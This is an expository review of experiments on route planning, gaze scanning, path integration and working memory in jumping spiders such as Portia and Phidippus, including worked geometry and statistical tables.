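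In *Spatial cognition in jumping spiders*, Gilbert and Perkins (2016) tested several species of *Phidippus*, a genus of jumping spiders not closely related to *Portia*. The spiders chose between two paths that both led to prey. When the paths differed in length by 15%, or 3.4 centimetres, the spiders had no significant preference. The larger the difference, up to 75% or 16.7 centimetres, the more likely they were to take the shorter path. This gradual change would be expected if the spiders compared the lengths by eye and made errors when the lengths were close.

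In a second experiment the paths were equally long, but one ended above the prey and the other the same distance below it. Most of the spiders took the upper path, from which they could jump down on the prey. This comes closer to choosing a route for its usefulness, because the end position affects the attack. But a spider that likes to climb would make the same choice with no prey in sight, so the result would be much more informative if the spiders were also tested on the two paths without prey.

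### A path to the preferred prey

In all of these studies, the alternative to prey was a leaf, an empty platform or more of the same prey. A sharper test of whether outcomes matter puts prey at the end of both paths and makes one more attractive than the other. *Odour priming of a mosquito-specialist predator's vision-based detouring decisions* (Cross and Jackson, 2021) did this with *Evarcha culicivora*, an East African jumping spider that specialises in blood-carrying mosquitoes.

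The spider stood on a starting platform. In some trials, it could see lures on top of two poles. One pole held a blood-carrying mosquito and the other a different kind of prey. In some trials, the experimenters added the odour of blood-carrying mosquitoes. More spiders took a detour to a pole when they could both see prey and smell mosquitoes than when they could do only one. With the odour present, they also chose the pole with the blood-carrying mosquito significantly more often than the other pole. The abstract gives no counts, so it is unclear how strong this preference was.

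This result is the clearest sign in the detour research that the value of the outcome affects where a jumping spider goes. General excitement at the sight of prey can't explain the result, because there was prey on both poles. Cross and Jackson attribute it to motivation and selective attention. They propose that the odour makes the spider more ready to hunt and more responsive to the sight of the mosquito associated with that odour.

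That explanation is compatible with a fairly simple process, in which the spider first chooses the more attractive target and only then looks for a way to reach it. It would never compare routes by the prey each leads to. An animal that works in this order can still plan, since it picks its path according to where the path leads. But the *Evarcha* experiment can't show whether a spider would ever choose less attractive prey with an easy path over more attractive prey with a hard one. A test that varied both the prey's attractiveness and the path's difficulty, as the four-track arena did, would need prey at the end of every track.

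### How unusual *Portia* is

Other jumping spiders besides *Portia* also succeed at the hardest version of the task. The 15 species that chose the correct walkway in Cross and Jackson's 2016 experiment all eat spiders and belong to the same subfamily as *Portia*, the Spartaeinae. Cross and Jackson also credit *Evarcha*, which eats mosquitoes and belongs to a different branch of the family, with planning detours.

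Aguilar-Argüello and colleagues nevertheless interpret earlier work as showing that *Portia* and a few other spartaeines can follow long detours without experience and without seeing the prey again, while other jumping spiders need either a moving target in view or some practice. They add that *Phidippus audax* failed at reversed-route detours, which *Trite* can manage. They also suggest that *Portia*'s ability to plan without experience may be unique among invertebrates, which seems too strong given how well its relatives did in 2016.

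Habitat may explain the differences. Aguilar Argüello's doctoral thesis, *Spatial abilities in jumping spiders*, includes both the four-track and the escape experiments. She ranks *Marpissa*'s beaches as the simplest habitat, *Trite*'s flax as more complex and *Portia*'s rainforest as the most complex. The spiders' performance improves in the same order, and she writes that the findings "tentatively support" the idea that complex habitats favour better navigation. The support is only tentative because the three species also differ in diet and ancestry. *Portia* is the only one of the three that eats spiders and the only one from a rainforest, and either could explain why it does better.

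No new detour experiment on jumping spiders appears to have followed the *Evarcha* study, but researchers have looked for planning in other tasks. Mason's *Are Jumping Spiders Capable of Innovation?* describes a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues of nest building in *Toxeus maxillosus*, an ant-mimicking jumping spider from Southeast Asia that prefers to build in corners. When the researchers put spiders in a dome with no corners, 36 of 38 still built nests, after waiting an average of nearly 19 hours, about twice as long as spiders in a square box. Wang and colleagues interpret the delay followed by continuous building as a sign of planning, but the spiders may have spent those hours looking for a corner.

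*Portia fimbriata* and *Trite*, an ordinary jumping spider, differed only in degree in the two experiments that tested both in the same apparatus, the reversed-route detours of 1994 and the escape task. The evidence for a larger difference comes from comparing separate experiments, which used different prey and different rules about which spiders counted. Aguilar-Argüello and colleagues did not test *Portia* in the four-track arena, so we don't know whether it would head for the flies or, like *Trite*, take the short way up to an empty platform.

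## What the spider looks at before it sets off

A jumping spider on top of a tower can choose the right path only if it learns something about where the paths go by looking around. The earlier experiments had recorded which path a spider took. In *Scanning and route selection in the jumping spider Portia labiata* (1999), Michael Tarsitano and Richard Andrew also recorded where it looked before it left. They proposed two rules that would lead its gaze along a complete route without the spider needing an overall picture of the scene.

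### Where the gaze rests

The spiders could see a lure and two routes to it. In some tests both routes were complete, and in others one had a gap. A gap changes very little in the scene, because the lure and most of the broken route stay where they were. A spider that avoids the broken route must therefore have responded in some way to its parts not joining up.

Early in scanning, the spiders looked at both routes. Later they looked mainly at the complete route, which they then tended to take. Their gaze shifted before they started walking, so they seem to choose a route while still at the lookout.

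The match between gaze and choice does not prove that looking caused the choice. A spider that had already settled on a route might look at it more. A complete route also offers more to look at than a broken one, so a spider's gaze could drift towards it for reasons unrelated to hunting. Tarsitano and Andrew's rules describe roughly this kind of drift, though it is also useful for hunting.

It is also hard to tell exactly where a spider is looking. Cross and Jackson used Tarsitano and Andrew's definition of a gaze fixation, counting one whenever the principal eyes pointed towards a particular part of the apparatus. An observer can judge this from the way the spider faces. But the retinas also move behind the lenses, and a shift of 30 degrees, which is within their range, moves the gaze more than 14 centimetres to the side at a distance of 25 centimetres. A spider that faces one rod could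 therefore be examining something well away from it. Such errors would make the record less accurate, but it is hard to see why they would bias it towards the complete route.

### Two rules for turning

A scanning spider follows two rules when it is looking at something horizontal, such as a rod. If the rod continues away from the lure, the spider keeps turning in the same direction. When the rod ends, the spider turns back towards the lure.

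A made-up layout shows what these rules do. The lure is straight ahead of the spider, and a horizontal rod runs out from the lure on each side. Each rod ends 60 degrees from the lure, at a pole that goes down to the ground. The left rod is complete, but the right rod has a gap just beyond 20 degrees. The spider turns 10 degrees at a time and looks once at each position.

First the spider turns left. At 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 degrees it sees rod and more rod beyond, so it keeps turning. At 60 degrees the rod ends at the pole, so the spider turns back, looking at the rod again at each position on the way. Then it turns right, where it sees rod at 10 and 20 degrees and nothing after that, so it turns back much sooner.

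| Direction of turn | Positions, in degrees from the lure | Looks |
|---|---|---|
| Left, along the complete rod | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 | 11 |
| Right, along the broken rod | 10, 20, 10 | 3 |

If the spider turns left and right equally often, 79% of its looks away from the lure (11 of every 14) fall on the complete route. Whenever it turns left, it looks at the left-hand pole, but it never looks at the right-hand pole because its gaze never crosses the gap. If it then walks to the only pole it has looked at, it will be on the route that leads to the lure.

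This spider never compares the two routes or remembers the layout of either. At each position it needs to know only which way it is turning, whether the rod continues, and where the lure is. It may not need to remember the lure's location, since the lure stays in view from the lookout and the secondary eyes see almost all the way round.

The tall, narrow retinas of the principal eyes may make a gap easy to detect. *Scene analysis in the natural environment* (Lewicki, Olshausen and colleagues, 2014) describes how these retinas sweep from side to side about once a second when the spider examines an object. A horizontal rod crosses the retina at one height and stays at about that height as the retina moves along it. When the rod ends, the signal from that part of the retina changes. The paper adds that the width of the sweep matches the width of the object, so the retinas already reverse near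 an object's edges. A spider that turns back at the end of a rod could be doing the same thing with its whole body, though this is only an inference from the anatomy.

The rules don't determine when the spider stops scanning or where it then walks, so it needs some further step to get from a pattern of looks to setting off. Walking to the pole where the longest turn ended would be enough.

They also don't explain why the spiders' gaze shifted over time. In the made-up layout, the complete route gets the same share of looks at the end of the scan as at the beginning, but real spiders came to favour it during the scan. A spider would do this if it turned more readily to the side where its gaze had recently travelled furthest, but that would require some memory from one turn to the next. The memory could be very small, perhaps no more than a bias to one side.

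It is also unclear why scanning takes so long. One trip to each side is enough in the example, but a trial in Cross and Jackson's water experiments was valid only if the spider looked at the important parts of the scene for at least four minutes. The narrow view of the principal eyes may be part of the reason. A rod that spans 60 degrees is about 15 times as wide as a 4-degree field of view, so the spider has to piece it together from many glimpses. Going over the same rod repeatedly would also let the spider correct mistakes, such as taking a shadow for a gap.

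### Choices after the spider has set off

Tarsitano later studied what *P. labiata* does once it is walking, in *Route selection by a jumping spider (Portia labiata) during the locomotory phase of a detour* (2006). *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* (Earl, 2023) quotes his conclusion that *Portia* "plans the initial stage of its detour". According to Tarsitano, the spider scans the possible route, picks out an unbroken path from start to goal, and then aims at an initial objective along it, much like Hill's secondary objective.

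On this account, the spider checks before it leaves that the whole path is unbroken, but decides only where to go first. A driver does something similar after checking on a map that a road goes all the way to the coast, then remembering only which exit to take and leaving later choices until they come up. *Extended spider cognition* (2017) cites Tarsitano's paper as an experimental demonstration of route planning, but on this account the spider plans only the first stage of the route.

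The behavior of the spiders in Cross and Jackson's 2016 experiment fits this account. Earl reports that they seemed intent on the start of the correct path as they climbed down the tower. He believes they were holding a whole plan in working memory, and that attending to the first step helped them retain it. But they would look just as intent if they had stored only the first step.

Planning in stages might also help explain why so many of the spiders that took the wrong route in 1997 gave up at the top of the first pole. If the pole was their initial objective, they had to choose again when they reached the top, and they may have found nothing there worth heading for. This does not explain why the spiders on the correct route went on, since they could not see the lure from there either.

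If the choice is settled before departure, the direction a spider faces just before it leaves should help predict where it ends up. Aguilar-Argüello and colleagues looked for this link in *Trite* and *Marpissa* in the four-track arena. They noted the last platform each spider faced before it set off and, following Tarsitano, interpreted this as its initial preference. They called a spider "decided" if it then took the track to that platform, and "undecided" if it took another.

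Decided spiders did not differ significantly from undecided ones in how often they chose a track with a fly, but the test was too weak to rule out a large difference. The odds ratio, which would be 1 if the two groups chose alike, had a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 12 in *Trite* and 0.8 to 15 in *Marpissa*. The data are therefore compatible with no difference and with a tenfold difference in the odds.

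The researchers also counted how often each spider turned towards the platforms while still on the central post. *Trite* turned towards the platform it eventually chose 3.3 times on average, and *Marpissa* 2.0 times. Among *Marpissa*, the spiders that finished their track had looked more often than those that gave up early. Looking more may have helped them remember where they were going, or spiders keener to hunt may have both looked more and walked further.

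Aguilar-Argüello and colleagues conclude that these spiders decide on a route before leaving, but find it difficult. Their results support this only weakly, and can't be used to test Tarsitano and Andrew's rules, because the researchers counted looks at the platforms but not looks along the tracks leading to them.

### Can a simple rule be a way of planning?

In *Beyond the Brain* (2011), the psychologist Louise Barrett grants that a scanning *Portia* looks very much as if it is weighing up its options, but argues that the way it sees, rather than foresight, explains its detours. On a simple-rule account like this, most of the complexity is in the layout of the branches and rods. The spider's eyes follow the edges in front of it, the edges lead to the right place, and the spider walks there.

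Barrett makes a similar argument about crickets, citing a robot that Barbara Webb built to test how females find singing males. The robot had two microphones for ears and turned towards the side whose circuit responded first. It reached a loudspeaker by a zigzag path much like a real cricket's. When Webb played songs from two speakers, it went to the louder one, even though she had not programmed it to choose between songs. It also failed in the same ways as real crickets when the song was too fast or too slow.

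The shared failures are the most persuasive part of that work, because many mechanisms can produce the same success but few will also produce the same mistakes. Tarsitano and Andrew's rules predict mistakes too. A spider that follows horizontal features should spend a long time looking along a rod that starts at the lure and stops in mid-air, and might even walk towards the far end. It might miss a gap in a vertical pole. If two rods crossed in its view, its gaze could slip from one to the other. If *Portia* made these mistakes, the case for the rules would be much stronger than it is now, because Tarsitano and Andrew proposed them to explain scans they had already recorded.

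Cross and Jackson say the spiders' choices don't fit such simple rules, and they describe the results of their 2016 experiment as examples of "genuine cognition based on representation".

Their results exclude some rules, such as taking the first path the spider meets, but not Tarsitano and Andrew's. A spider that followed the correct walkway with its eyes, from the box of prey back to the platform, would find the right starting point even if the wrong walkway were closer. Emptying the boxes after it had left the top of the tower would make no difference, because it would already have traced the route. The rules are also consistent with the finding that no spider in the 2019 experiment took the walkway after seeing leaves, because the scan they describe is organised around prey, and those spiders had seen none.

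The causeway result from the 2019 experiment is harder to explain with the two rules. The causeway ran straight from the platform towards the box, so a spider on the tower would have had to move its gaze up and down to follow it. The rules are about turning left and right along a horizontal feature, so they do not apply to it. Yet more than three times as many spiders chose the walkway when the causeway was missing. Either they noticed the open water only after they had climbed down, or their scanning involves more than the two rules. A broader rule for following any continuous surface might cover both paths, but it would need support from gaze records.

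Following a simple rule can be a way of planning, although both sides treat the two as alternatives. A person solving a printed maze can put a finger on the exit and trace backwards, turning back at every dead end. This takes very little memory and no grasp of the maze as a whole, but it finds the route before the person sets off and lets them choose an entrance because of where it leads. If *Portia* traces routes with its eyes in the same way, and then walks to the pole that its scan has connected with the prey, it has planned the start of its detour.

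Barrett may well be right that the spider solves the detour mostly by looking. However, the experiment with the emptied boxes suggests that the spider does this looking before it sets off and uses the result to guide where it goes. A purely perceptual rule that steered the spider from moment to moment, like the robot cricket's, would have had no prey to respond to once the boxes were emptied. The spider therefore has to retain something from the scan until it reaches the walkway.

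The scanning rules weaken claims about how much the spider stores. Lewicki and colleagues interpret the 1997 detours as evidence that jumping spiders form persistent representations of the three-dimensional layout of a scene. A spider that traces a path with its eyes doesn't need such a representation. While it stands on the tower, it can always look at the layout again, and when it leaves, it needs to remember only a single destination. *Portia* may store much more than that, but choosing the correct path is not evidence that it does.

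### Following the retinas directly

Researchers can now track a jumping spider's gaze much more precisely than by noting which way it faces. For *Lateral eyes direct principal eyes as jumping spiders track objects* (2018), Elizabeth Jakob and colleagues held *Phidippus audax* in front of a screen and used an eye-tracker to film the moving retinas of its principal eyes. The retinas followed a moving object, but not when the researchers covered the anterior lateral eyes, the secondary eyes on either side of the principal pair.

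Earl summarises other experiments on the same species, which found that this guidance depends on both what appears at the edge of the spider's view and what it is already looking at. An image that grew larger, as if approaching, drew the principal eyes towards it, but a shrinking image did not. Spiders were also less likely to shift their gaze to a new image if they were already looking at a picture of a cockroach than at an oval or a blank screen.

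This suggests a simple explanation for why a spider turns back towards the lure when a rod ends. The secondary eyes may keep drawing the principal eyes towards the lure, but an unbroken rod may hold the principal eyes' gaze until the rod ends and they return to the lure. The spider would then follow Tarsitano and Andrew's rule without having to remember where the lure was. If so, it should turn back less reliably when the lure is motionless or when the experimenter covers the secondary eyes that face it.

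An eye-tracker could also test the rules. An experimenter could show *Portia* a picture of prey with a rod on each side, one of them broken, and see whether the retinas move along each rod, stop at the gap and return. While the spider was looking at the intact rod, the experimenter could repair the broken one on the screen. A spider that relied only on what was in front of it would follow the repaired rod to the end the next time it looked that way, but one that remembered the gap would keep neglecting that side, at least for a while. Continued neglect would be direct evidence that memory builds up during scanning.

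Such an experiment would leave out part of the normal behaviour, because a spider fixed in front of a screen can't turn its body. Both rods would have to fit within the range that its retinas can cover without a turn. The spider also couldn't walk to the route it had picked out, so the experimenter would have to release it in front of a real pair of routes to test whether its gaze predicted its choice.

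## How jumping spiders keep track of prey they can no longer see

At least some jumping spiders remember where prey is after they lose sight of it, and correct that memory as they move. A spider that has picked out the right walkway from a tower doesn't need to do this, because the walkway will take it to the prey. The best evidence comes from Hill (1979), *Orientation by Jumping Spiders of the Genus Phidippus*, which is older than any of the controlled experiments on *Portia*. Hill showed spiders a fly, took it away as they set off, and measured where they looked for it after they had moved.

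These spiders belong to a different genus from *Portia* and were tested differently. Hill worked mainly with *Phidippus pulcherrimus* from Florida. He kept only the spiders that would repeatedly chase his lure, a dead housefly on a long hair. He fed them only when their abdomens had visibly shrunk, and he tested some hundreds of times. He reports that nearly all the spiders he saw could make a detour, including the ones he rejected. Even so, his figures come from a few keen and practised animals, whereas each *Portia* in the two-route experiments contributed a single trial.

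### Turning to face a missing fly

*Phidippus* waits near the tops of plants in open fields, where it can reach most of what it sees only by an indirect route. On the way to prey, it often stops and turns to face where the prey should be, which Hill called a reorientation. In one hunt that he photographed, Hill removed a hanging fly as soon as a male faced it. The spider turned aside, walked to the stem of the plant, turned to face where the fly had been, and then climbed on towards it.

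Spiders usually hold this position for several seconds, long enough for an observer to line up the body with a scale. To check his readings, Hill sometimes presented the fly again in the direction he thought the spider was facing. The spider never made a turn of any size towards it, so he judged his readings to be within 5 to 10 degrees of the true direction.

### Heading for something other than the prey

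Hill also tested how *Phidippus* chooses its first move. He joined four upright dowels with strips of green paper, so that the spider could reach the fly only by crossing a strip off to one side. He alternated between two mirror-image versions, one needing a left turn and the other a right turn.

Two female *P. pulcherrimus* turned to face the connection before setting off, and ran towards it, in all of their trials (41 for one and 40 for the other). A female and a male of a larger species, *P. regius*, were less consistent. The female turned to face it in 30 of 38 trials and ran towards it in 34, while the male turned to face it in 34 of 40 and ran towards it in 35.

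Alternating the two versions rules out a habit of always turning the same way. But the spiders could still have learned over dozens of trials that green paper leads to the fly, and the totals do not separate early trials from later ones. When Hill gave spiders similar problems with no obvious route, they made a long series of turns, presumably looking for one.

In the successful trials, the connection was the spider's secondary objective. Hill thought such objectives were enough to explain why his spiders usually took the most direct route available. A stem allows movement in only two directions, and the spider picks the one that brings it closer to its current objective. It can choose a new objective after each reorientation, so it can follow a complicated route by making a series of easy choices.

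Tarsitano and Jackson consider this modest explanation too simple for *Portia*. A spider that has chosen a branch to head for can easily work out which way to go along a stem, but the explanation also leaves out how the spider first finds a branch that connects with the prey. Tarsitano and Andrew's scanning rules might supply that step.

Hill saw the same kind of movement when the spiders were not hunting. A young *P. princeps* stopped to look at a cluster of leaves, reached it by a detour, and used the leaves to support the silk sac in which it moulted. A male *P. audax* made a long detour towards a female 20 centimetres away, stopping at first to display to her. So *Phidippus* can use secondary objectives to reach shelter and mates as well as food.

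### How far the spider should turn

Reorientation is a harder problem than it may seem, because the direction of the prey changes as the spider walks. Suppose a spider on a straight bar sees a fly at distance D, at an angle θ from the direction in which it is about to walk. The fly is then D cos θ ahead, measured along the bar, and D sin θ to the side. After the spider has walked a distance S, the fly is still D sin θ to the side, but only D cos θ − S ahead. The angle that the spider now needs, θc, is therefore given by:

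tan θc = D sin θ / (D cos θ − S)

A fly 19.4 centimetres away at 35 degrees is 15.9 centimetres ahead of the spider and 11.1 centimetres to the side. After the spider walks 8 centimetres forward, the fly is 7.9 centimetres ahead, so tan θc is 11.1 divided by 7.9, or about 1.41, and the spider should turn about 55 degrees. If it turned only 35 degrees, its line of sight would miss the fly's position by 4.6 centimetres.

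Hill first tested this on a horizontal bar in a circular arena, where he could drop the fly out of sight between two paper walls as the spider set off. One female completed 322 trials. She turned further when the fly had first appeared at a wider angle, and her turns were generally larger than the original angle, as the geometry requires.

A simple rule could produce the same pattern. The correct turn is always somewhat larger than the original angle, so a spider could do fairly well by always adding the same small amount. Hill recognised this and ran another series with the angle fixed at 35 degrees and the fly at a constant distance. The spiders varied the length of the walk by stopping sooner or later. The further they walked, the further they turned, which a fixed addition cannot explain.

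A spider could still manage this without registering how far away the fly was, by adding more to its turn the longer it had been walking. The distance of the fly should make a large difference, however, if the spider takes it into account. For a walk of 8 centimetres and an original angle of 35 degrees, the formula gives these turns at the four distances that Hill used:

| Distance of the fly at the start | Correct turn after an 8 cm walk |
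|---|---|
| 8.6 cm | 101° |
| 13.6 cm | 68° |
| 19.4 cm | 55° |
| 24.4 cm | 49° |

### Working out the distance the spider registered

Hill couldn't observe directly how far away a spider took the fly to be, but he could calculate the distance at which its turn would have been exactly right. Rearranging the formula gives this distance, H, in terms of the turn the spider actually made, θr:

H = S / (cos θ − sin θ / tan θr)

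If the spider in the example above walks 8 centimetres and turns 60 degrees instead of 55, H is 16.4 centimetres, and if it turns 50 degrees, H is 23.7 centimetres. An error of 5 degrees changes the estimate by three or four centimetres, so a single trial is weak evidence and researchers need the average over many trials.

For one female, the average estimate was 12.8 centimetres when the fly was 13.6 centimetres away. Her estimates rose significantly when Hill moved the fly from 8.6 to 13.6 centimetres, and again when he moved it to 19.4. A rule based only on the length of the walk would not produce this result. The spider must have registered something about the fly's distance before the fly disappeared, and used that information after walking. Estimates stayed accurate up to a distance of 10 to 20 centimetres, depending on the spider.

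Part of that limit may come from the method. Moving the fly from 19.4 to 24.4 centimetres away changes the correct turn by only about 5 degrees, which is no more than the likely error in reading the spider's direction. Hill also left out turns of less than 40 degrees, presumably because the formula gives very large distances when the turn is close to the original 35. For a fly 24.4 centimetres away, the correct turn after a 4-centimetre walk is 41 degrees, so this cutoff would remove many turns that were too small but none that were too large, lowering the average distance estimate for distant flies. *Phidippus* may be able to register distances beyond 20 centimetres even though this experiment could not detect that ability.

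### Runs in darkness

The spider could get the angle right by watching its surroundings, for instance by noting a mark on the wall behind the fly. Hill therefore switched off the light as soon as another female turned to run. He counted only the trials in which she finished reorienting before the light came back on several seconds later. In one, she was already preparing to jump toward the fly when the light returned.

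She always turned to the correct side of the bar, and her turns followed the angles the formula predicted. After walks averaging 6.8 centimetres, she turned an average of 12.6 degrees further than the original angle. For a fly 25 centimetres away at 45 degrees, roughly the middle of the range tested, the exact correction for such a walk is about 13 degrees. The fly was gone, so she can't have learned this by seeing where it was after each turn.

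So *Phidippus* can use information from its own movements to correct its memory of where the fly was. This is an example of path integration, in which an animal keeps a running record of the distances and directions it has moved, and so knows where some other place lies. Many other spiders do this too. *Insights Into Spatial Orientation and Cognition in Tarantulas* describes it as apparently the main way spiders find their way home.

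*Cupiennius salei*, a large hunting spider, uses strain sensors in its legs to find its way back to where it caught prey. *A spider in motion* describes experiments in which Seyfarth and Barth separated a spider from a fly it had caught and gently drove the spider away. A few minutes later, it walked back to the place of capture from at least 70 centimetres away, in complete darkness and with its eyes covered. It did much worse when the researchers disabled these sensors.

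The wolf spider *Lycosa tarentula* copes less well without light. Ortega-Escobar (2006), in *Role of the Anterior Lateral Eyes of the Wolf Spider Lycosa tarentula*, reports that it turns at roughly the right angle for its burrow when it has light, even without the sun or polarised light to guide it, but at a random angle in darkness.

*Phidippus* had only seen the fly from a distance, so to face the right way it had to combine the fly's direction and distance, judged by sight, with a record of its own walk. *Cupiennius* was homing and needed only a record of its own movements, because it had already been at the place it returned to.

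### Which way is up

The spider also uses gravity as a reference. In one test, Hill let spiders jump at a fly from a paper disc and pulled the fly away as they leapt. A spider that missed swung on its safety line, climbed back up the silk and at once turned towards the height where the fly had been. It could not have worked out the direction from anything visible on the disc. Hill had to pool results from 13 spiders, because after several misses each would jump only when the fly was too close for him to remove in time.

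Hill then tested whether the spiders used gravity or the direction of their route to remember where the fly was. The spider stood on a bar inside a plain white cylinder, with the fly in the same vertical plane as the bar. As the spider began to run, Hill swung the bar through 90 degrees. A spider that remembered the fly's direction relative to the bar would look 90 degrees the wrong way, but one that remembered the fly's angle above or below the horizontal would still look in the right direction.

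The spiders used gravity to keep track of the prey. The clearest data come from 105 trials with one male, chosen because his long, fast runs left time to turn the bar smoothly. In a similar experiment in the horizontal plane, where gravity could not guide them, the spiders relied on the direction of the bar even when visual cues conflicted with it. Hill points out that gravity is a dependable guide on a plant, where leaves and stems bend under the spider's weight.

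A spider that climbs straight up a stem can't use gravity or the direction of its route to remember which side of the stem the fly was on. To test this case, Hill built an artificial plant with identical branches pointing in four directions. The spider saw the fly by one of the branches and then wound its way up the stem, often for more than 30 centimetres, while Hill turned the whole plant by 90 degrees. The spider could then face either the fly's original direction in the room or the branch where it had seen the fly, which now pointed elsewhere.

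| Surroundings | Trials | Faced the original direction | Faced the original branch | Faced another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white cylinder | 210 | 10 | 177 | 23 |
| Open room | 202 | 87 | 110 | 5 |
| Outdoors in sunlight | 112 | 88 | 22 | 2 |
| White cylinder, open to blue sky | 163 | 9 | 134 | 20 |

Inside the plain cylinder, the four spiders faced the original branch in 84% of trials. They may have kept track of their own turns around the stem or kept the branch in sight for as much of the climb as possible. With a view of the room, they faced the fly's original direction much more often, and they usually did so outdoors. Hill notes that shadows on the plant could have helped them outdoors. A patch of blue sky made no difference, so there is no sign that *Phidippus* uses the pattern of polarised light overhead, as some other spiders do.

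### Movement in three dimensions

On a real plant, the spider moves both up and sideways during a single pursuit. Hill tested eight *P. pulcherrimus* on a vertical dowel with paper leaves. Each spider started level with the fly, but to reach it had to go first to a leaf higher up and off to one side. From there, the fly's position was below the spider and towards the other side, so a spider that accounted for its own movement would have to correct its direction both vertically and horizontally.

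The spider corrected both its horizontal and vertical direction in 158 of 198 trials, only the horizontal in 18, only the vertical in 20, and neither in 2. Hill scored strictly by counting any unclear turn as a failure, but coarsely by counting any turn clearly downwards and to the correct side as a success, however far it was from the fly.

The spiders got the horizontal direction right in 89% of trials and the vertical in 90%. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, we would expect about 158 trials to be right in both directions and about 2 to be wrong in both, which is almost exactly what happened. Spiders that sometimes forgot the fly completely would have failed in both directions more often, so these errors look more like small misjudgements in one direction at a time.

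To calculate the prey's new height exactly, a spider needs the prey's original distance and direction and the length of its own walk. With these it could also calculate the prey's current distance, and so the prey's full position in space. This geometry led Hill to the stronger conclusion that the spider behaves as if it had an "integrated world view", though he called this only a functional equivalent inferred from behaviour.

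The formulas give the correct answer, but the spider may reach it without doing anything like trigonometry. It could remember only the fly's direction and distance and adjust both slightly with each step. In the earlier example, after the first centimetre of the walk, the fly is about 1.8 degrees further round and 0.8 centimetres closer. By repeating such small adjustments, the spider would arrive at a direction of 55 degrees for the fly after 8 centimetres, without remembering where it started or having a map of the plant.

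### Does *Portia* do this too?

Choosing a walkway and updating the position of prey are separate abilities. To follow a walkway, a spider only needs to remember a fixed place to head for. The female in the dark had to remember where her unseen prey was and update its position relative to her as she moved, which is a fuller form of representation than remembering where a path begins. But it is not planning, because a spider that tracks a fly perfectly may still choose its path one branch at a time.

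No one appears to have tested *Portia* as Hill tested *Phidippus*, by removing the prey and measuring the angle of the spider's turn. The turns that *P. fimbriata* made at the top of the first pole in 1994 don't show whether it can keep track of hidden prey, because the lure was in view. In 1997 the spiders couldn't see the lure from there, but Tarsitano and Jackson did not report which way the spiders faced.

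Aguilar-Arguello and colleagues counted how often *Trite* and *Marpissa* reoriented after the fly had gone out of sight. The *Marpissa* that finished their track turned towards the platform more often on the way than those that gave up. But the platform may have remained visible, and a count of turns does not show whether a spider would correct its angle for an object it could no longer see. Their view that *Portia* does not need constant updates on a long detour rests on the field observations in Queensland, where nobody could measure what the spider remembered.

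*Portia* is known to have one small part of this ability, a tendency to follow a forced turn with one in the opposite direction, even in the dark. Taylor (1995), in *Jumping Spiders Alternate Turns in the Absence of Visual Cues*, used infra-red light to film *P. fimbriata*, three other jumping spiders and a nocturnal spider in what was darkness to them. Each spider walked along a narrow runway that forced it to turn 90 degrees left or right, and 5 centimetres later it could turn either way. All five species more often turned opposite to the forced turn, which would bring them back to their original heading.

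*Portia* therefore retains some trace of its last turn without seeing anything. Taylor thinks the information probably comes from the movement of the legs, since those on the outside of a turn move differently from those on the inside. But many kinds of animals alternate turns like this, and the task involves no target or distance. The result shows that *Portia* has one of the abilities involved in tracking unseen prey, but not whether it combines that ability with what it has seen.

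Even if it does, the method would be less accurate on long detours. Hill's spiders mostly walked a few centimetres before they turned to look, while some routes in the 1997 experiment were more than a metre long. Until the spider sees the prey again, each error in distance or direction adds to the uncertainty about where the prey is. A spider that misjudged its heading by 10 degrees along 50 centimetres of rod would misplace the prey by nearly 9 centimetres, or about nine body lengths of an adult *P. fimbriata*. On a walkway without forks, following the walkway would be more reliable than steering by the prey's estimated position.

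## What the spider expects to find at the end of the route

A spider on its way to prey it can't see may remember only where to go. It may also remember what it saw there, in which case it could tell on arrival if something had changed. Cross and Jackson tested this in *P. africana* by swapping the prey while it was out of the spider's sight.

The method comes from research on babies. Mason, in *Spiders*, gives the example of a toy fire engine that disappears behind one side of a barrier. If a stuffed rabbit comes out on the other side, a baby tends to stare at it longer than it would have stared at the fire engine. The baby must have kept some record of the fire engine, or the rabbit would not be surprising. Psychologists use the term expectancy violation for a change in behaviour when a scene differs from one seen earlier. They take the change as a sign that the baby or animal remembered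 the earlier scene.

Tests of what babies and monkeys expect usually measure how long they look. Cross and Jackson instead recorded how *Portia* responded to the prey, because a hungry *Portia* will readily leap at a spider a few body lengths away, and a leap is easier to score than a gaze. Looking time would also be an awkward measure because *Portia* often inspects a scene for a minute or more before acting.

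### Prey that changes behind a shutter

Cross and Jackson (2013), in *Specialised use of working memory by Portia africana, a spider-eating salticid*, tested adult female spiders that were 9 millimetres long and had not eaten for a week. They put each spider on a steel ramp that sloped up towards a window, with a lure in front of the window, 50 millimetres from the top of the ramp. Once the spider had stood at the top and faced the lure for 30 seconds, they pulled the lure back and lowered an opaque shutter. After 90 seconds, they raised the shutter to show either the same lure or a different one, and gave the spider five minutes to leap.

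The researchers made the lures from four species that live alongside *P. africana* in Kenya. Two were species of *Argyrodes*, small spiders that steal insects from other spiders' webs. The others were the orb-weavers *Pycnacantha tribulis* and *Arachnura scorpionoides*, the second of which has a brown form and a yellow form. The test spiders had grown up in the laboratory on other prey and had never encountered any of these species. Each spider was tested once, and each group contained 35 or 50 spiders.

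Fewer spiders leapt when the type of prey had changed. The table compares each change with control trials in which the first lure reappeared. Chi-square measures how far the two attack rates differ. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty.

| First lure | Second lure | Chi-square | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Argyrodes* species 1 | *Argyrodes* species 2 | 17.88 | below 0.001 |
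| *Argyrodes* species 2 | *Argyrodes* species 1 | 7.93 | 0.005 |
| *Pycnacantha* | Brown *Arachnura* | 23.03 | below 0.001 |
| Brown *Arachnura* | *Pycnacantha* | 32.20 | below 0.001 |
| Brown *Arachnura* | Yellow *Arachnura* | 7.62 | 0.006 |
| Yellow *Arachnura* | Brown *Arachnura* | 6.13 | 0.013 |

Cross and Jackson plot the attack rates as bars without stating the percentages, but the group sizes and chi-square values allow a rough estimate of the drops. If about half the spiders in a comparison leapt, a chi-square of 32.20 means a drop of 60 to 70 percentage points, and 6.13 means a drop of just under 30. The drops would be smaller if the share that leapt was far from half.

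In eight other comparisons, the prey stayed the same type but came back turned by 90 or 180 degrees. None of these changes had a significant effect. One reached a chi-square of 4.20, which missed the stricter threshold Cross and Jackson set to allow for repeated tests on the same data. Tests on groups of this size would miss a drop of 20 percentage points more than half the time, so orientation may have a weak effect. It can't be a large one, because the eight chi-square values add up to only 10.95. Chance alone would give about 8, and the six values in the table add up to about 95.

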